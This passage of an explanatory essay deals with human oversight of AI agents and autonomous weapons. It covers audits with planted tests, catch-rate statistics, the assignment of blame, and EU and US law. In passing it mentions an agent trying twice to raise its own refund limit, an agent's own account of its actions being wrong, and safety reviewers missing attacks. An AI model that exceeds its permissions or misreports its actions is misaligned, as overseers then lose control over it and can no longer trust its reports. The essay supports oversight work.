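Nearly all of these practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry spoke of first building confidence, then seeing how to "incrementally release the human." A practitioner in defense surveillance said that national law, rather than the technology, prevented such a move for lethal decisions, and expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

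Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the interviews can't show how common these expectations are. They also can't show that the moves would be safe, because confidence can grow for bad reasons. Employees who approve every refund and hear of no trouble will come to trust the agent, even if frauds are going unnoticed.

The underwater consultant told a story that suggests a better standard. Engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. The earlier tests had justified confidence in what the vehicle did before the change, but the engineers relied on them for its new behavior too.

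Suppose the shop wants to stop approving refunds between $50 and $100 and instead hold each payment for four hours, so that an employee who is watching can cancel it. Before making the change, the manager should know how often the agent is wrong about refunds of this size, based on a random sample that someone else has checked. The manager also needs to know how many of those errors employees catch when approving refunds, because dropping approval gives up only the protection it was providing. A rehearsal should also have shown that an employee can find and cancel a bad payment within four hours. It would help to write down in advance what result would bring the approvals back, because few managers will choose to reinstate the extra work.

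### An audit of the shop's agent

The manager can start the audit by recording the stated level for each kind of action and what the log should contain if people are following it. The manager can then compare this record with the log. The table uses made-up data for one month.

| Action | Stated level | Expected in the log | Found in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $50 | In the loop | An approval for every payment | 400 payments, 340 approvals |
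| Courier booking | On the loop | Someone opens the list of bookings every hour | Nobody opens it between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. |
| Refund of $50 or less | Out of the loop, with a cap per customer | No customer above the cap | No customer above the cap |
| Raise its own refund limit | Not permitted | No successful attempts | Two attempts, both blocked |

An employee had clicked "don't ask again" on a busy afternoon, and the agent made the 60 missing refunds before anyone noticed. Those refunds were out of the loop, and so were the evening's courier bookings if the courier comes at 8 a.m. The two blocked attempts did no harm, but the manager should find out why the agent made them.

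The log has to come from the payment system or from the program around the model, because an agent's own account may be wrong, as Replit's was. Times are also useful, because if an employee approved 90 of the 340 refunds within two seconds of seeing each one, nobody opened those 90 orders.

A log can't show whether the people who took longer would have noticed a fraud. To test this, the manager can plant test prompts, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. The shop could create a fake request to send $180 to an unknown card and mark it in the payment system so that no money is sent if someone approves it.

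The tests should resemble mistakes and frauds the shop has seen, and some should come late in a shift, when people are tired. The manager also has to count how many genuine requests employees refuse, since someone who refuses everything will catch every test. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. If the manager punishes people for missing a test, they will probably protect themselves by refusing honest customers.

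The same tests work on an automated reviewer, as long as its developers haven't seen them. When Apollo Research tested auto mode, it withheld one set of attacks from Anthropic so that Anthropic couldn't adjust the reviewer to those cases. After Anthropic strengthened it, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

The audit should end with a rehearsed halt. For the database agent, a colleague could start a harmless runaway job that deletes dummy records at 200 a second, without telling the engineer when. The number of records missing at the end reflects the speed of the whole process, including the time the engineer took to notice. The rehearsal also shows whether the stop button reaches the helpers and any programs they have started. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September, and a rehearsal can reveal that kind of fault before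 an emergency. The engineer should repeat the rehearsal whenever the model, the tools or the person on duty changes.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the shop's employees catch all 20 planted refunds. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)²⁰. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

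The employees could be missing about 14 percent of bad refunds and still have a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. More tests would slowly narrow the range of plausible miss rates.

| Tests, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one miss in 20 tests, the bound rises to about 22 percent.

The result also describes the team as a whole rather than each employee. If ten employees each receive two of the tests, an employee who catches both could still have a miss rate of up to 78 percent by the same calculation.

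Small tests are much better at identifying a bad reviewer than at confirming a good one. A reviewer who catches only half of bad refunds has a 3 percent chance of catching all five in a test of five, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching all 20 in a test of 20. A shop that can run only a few tests should still run them.

The tests may make employees seem more careful than they usually are. If 1 in 50 genuine requests shouldn't be paid, a month with 400 requests contains about eight bad ones. Adding twenty tests that month would more than triple the share of bad requests, and employees who find bad requests more often may look harder for them. Spreading the tests over several months would reduce this effect.

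The manager should then use the measured catch rate to adjust the oversight level. The shop set its approval threshold at $50 on the assumption that employees catch half of bad refunds. If they catch only a quarter in the tests, reviewing a $50 refund saves $0.25 and costs $0.50. The manager could raise the threshold to $100, or try to improve the prompt first and test again.

### Who answers for a mistake

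When an audit or accident reveals a bad approval, the easiest person to blame is whoever gave it. A military operator who approves an attack has at least been trained, holds a rank, and works under commanders who set the rules and share the responsibility. The person approving an agent's action may be a customer, like the owner of the broken kettle, who has no training in what the agent can do and no superior to ask.

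In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Elish called the human in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organization behind it.

DiNapoli applies the idea to the destroyer John S. McCain. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the navigation system with dereliction of duty. In a later investigation, the Navy acknowledged that designers tend to add automation for its economic benefits without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. But according to a news report that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the ship's system had faced any known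 consequences.

A permission prompt can shift blame in the same way. Suppose the kettle's owner approves a courier booking and the agent sends the kettle to the wrong address. The log will show the owner's approval but not the designer's decision to leave the address off the screen.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight assigned to them. An agency can then cite the human check to justify adopting a flawed algorithm, which gives the algorithm undeserved legitimacy. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit their case to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

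Whether the first part of this argument holds depends on the task. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, while the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received about aircraft. The second part is harder to dismiss, because an organization that never tests its reviewers cannot know which group they resemble. Green's remedy is essentially the shop's audit, done publicly before launch.

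Naming a human is still worthwhile, because a customer whose refund went to a thief needs someone who can examine the case, reverse the decision and pay compensation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, similarly want a human to serve as an "accountability attractor," so that responsibility can attach to a person when a weapon causes unlawful harm. Crootof and colleagues also include accountability among their nine roles for a human in the loop.

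The two positions conflict only if the person named is the one who approved the action. An employee who approved a bad refund may remember what was on the screen but can't change the prompt, the workload or the refund limit. The manager who set the oversight level can change all three, so it makes more sense to name the manager.

### What EU and US law would require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The shop's refund agent would probably not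 count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

The most detailed proposal in the United States concerns weapons. The defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June still leaves the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, but it adds a list of required features. According to Liang, operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its use, and the system must have fail-safes for manual control and records of how it selected its targets.

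| | EU AI Act | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk civilian AI | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state | A way to intervene or terminate, with fail-safes for manual control |
| Records | Automatic logs (Article 12) | Target selection data and logic |
| Failures | Providers report serious incidents to authorities (Article 73) | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
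| Status | Due to apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Approved in committee in June 2026 |

The bill may be less strict than the list suggests. The committee took substantial portions of it from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Kelly's bill, as published on GovInfo, applies the list only "to the maximum extent practicable" and requires supervision and termination "when appropriate given system design." If the committee's bill keeps those qualifiers, the Pentagon could argue that a missile nobody can recall after launch meets the standard, because its design leaves no way to intervene.

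The Pentagon's testing office would do most of the checking, and would have to make sure that systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries. Liang notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. That could leave it without the staff to find out whether required human supervision is happening, which would make the requirement much less useful.

The bill, S. 4784, went onto the Senate calendar on June 15 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Both chambers must agree on one text before it can become law.

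Neither Article 14 nor the Senate text, as Liang describes it, relies on the loop labels. The EU law describes what overseers must be able to do and lets the measures vary with the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Its nearest equivalent to an in-the-loop rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For most uses of that technology, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

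The committee's language largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would sort systems by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to military personnel and civilians (U.S. Senate, 2026). A system's category would therefore depend on the harm it could do. The shop graded its agent's actions in a similar way.

Leaving out the labels avoids arguments about where a loop begins, but it doesn't solve the drift problem. Overseers could have a stop button, training and full authority and still approve everything. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively," which a regulator could test with planted cases. Kelly's bill would go further in one respect, by making the Pentagon publish testing standards with benchmarks for how well humans and machines perform as a team, but neither it nor Article 14 sets a minimum catch rate.

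The incident repository is the provision most worth copying. It would include near misses, which an organization otherwise tends to forget because nothing went wrong. The shop would record the two blocked attempts to raise the refund limit and any planted test that an employee approved.

### Meaningful human control

DiNapoli and many others would replace the loop labels with the standard of "meaningful human control." The British advocacy group Article 36 made the phrase central to the debate over autonomous weapons. In a 2014 paper, it argued that existing law and practice assume human control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects.

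Amoroso and Tamburrini give several reasons for the phrase's success. Governments can understand it without technical knowledge. It shifts the debate from what counts as autonomous to how much control people should have, a question they think negotiators are more likely to settle. Its "constructive ambiguity" also lets states with different positions keep talking.

The phrase's ambiguity is also the main complaint about it. States have never agreed on a definition, and Just Security considers it as unclear as "appropriate levels of human judgment." DiNapoli compares four proposed definitions, from Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Red Cross and CNAS. All but CNAS's require that a person be able to intervene. DiNapoli rejects that requirement as too narrow and inconsistent with how states already use weapons, and would require only that a human be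 able to understand and shape the system's outcomes.

These differences matter as much for the database agent as for a missile. Suppose the engineer tests the overnight copying job, limits the agent's access and goes to bed. ICRAC wants the person in charge to be able to see and react to unexpected changes and to abort quickly, which an engineer can't do while asleep. CNAS wants informed decisions, enough information, a tested system and trained operators, so the same engineer could meet its standard. DiNapoli's definition probably allows the arrangement too, since the engineer shaped the outcome in advance. But people can disagree about how well an engineer understands an agent's behavior, just as they disagree about where to draw the loop.

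An operator's understanding may be the hardest part to verify. A separate Just Security article on protecting civilians warns that opaque AI systems can leave operators unable to tell when the output is unreliable. Such an operator may sincerely report being in control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the meaning of the phrase is unsettled and try to define it. They reject a single level of control for all weapons. Instead, they require a high level of human control over selecting and engaging targets by default, with exceptions only for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on internationally. This makes the standard stricter, but someone still has to check that crews in the field follow it.

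The competing definitions are more useful to the shop as audit questions. ICRAC asks whether the person had enough time to deliberate, which the manager can check against the times in the approval log. CNAS asks whether the person had enough information, which the manager can judge from the prompt that person saw. Article 36 asks whether someone could have intervened in time, which the manager can test by rehearsing a halt and timing it.
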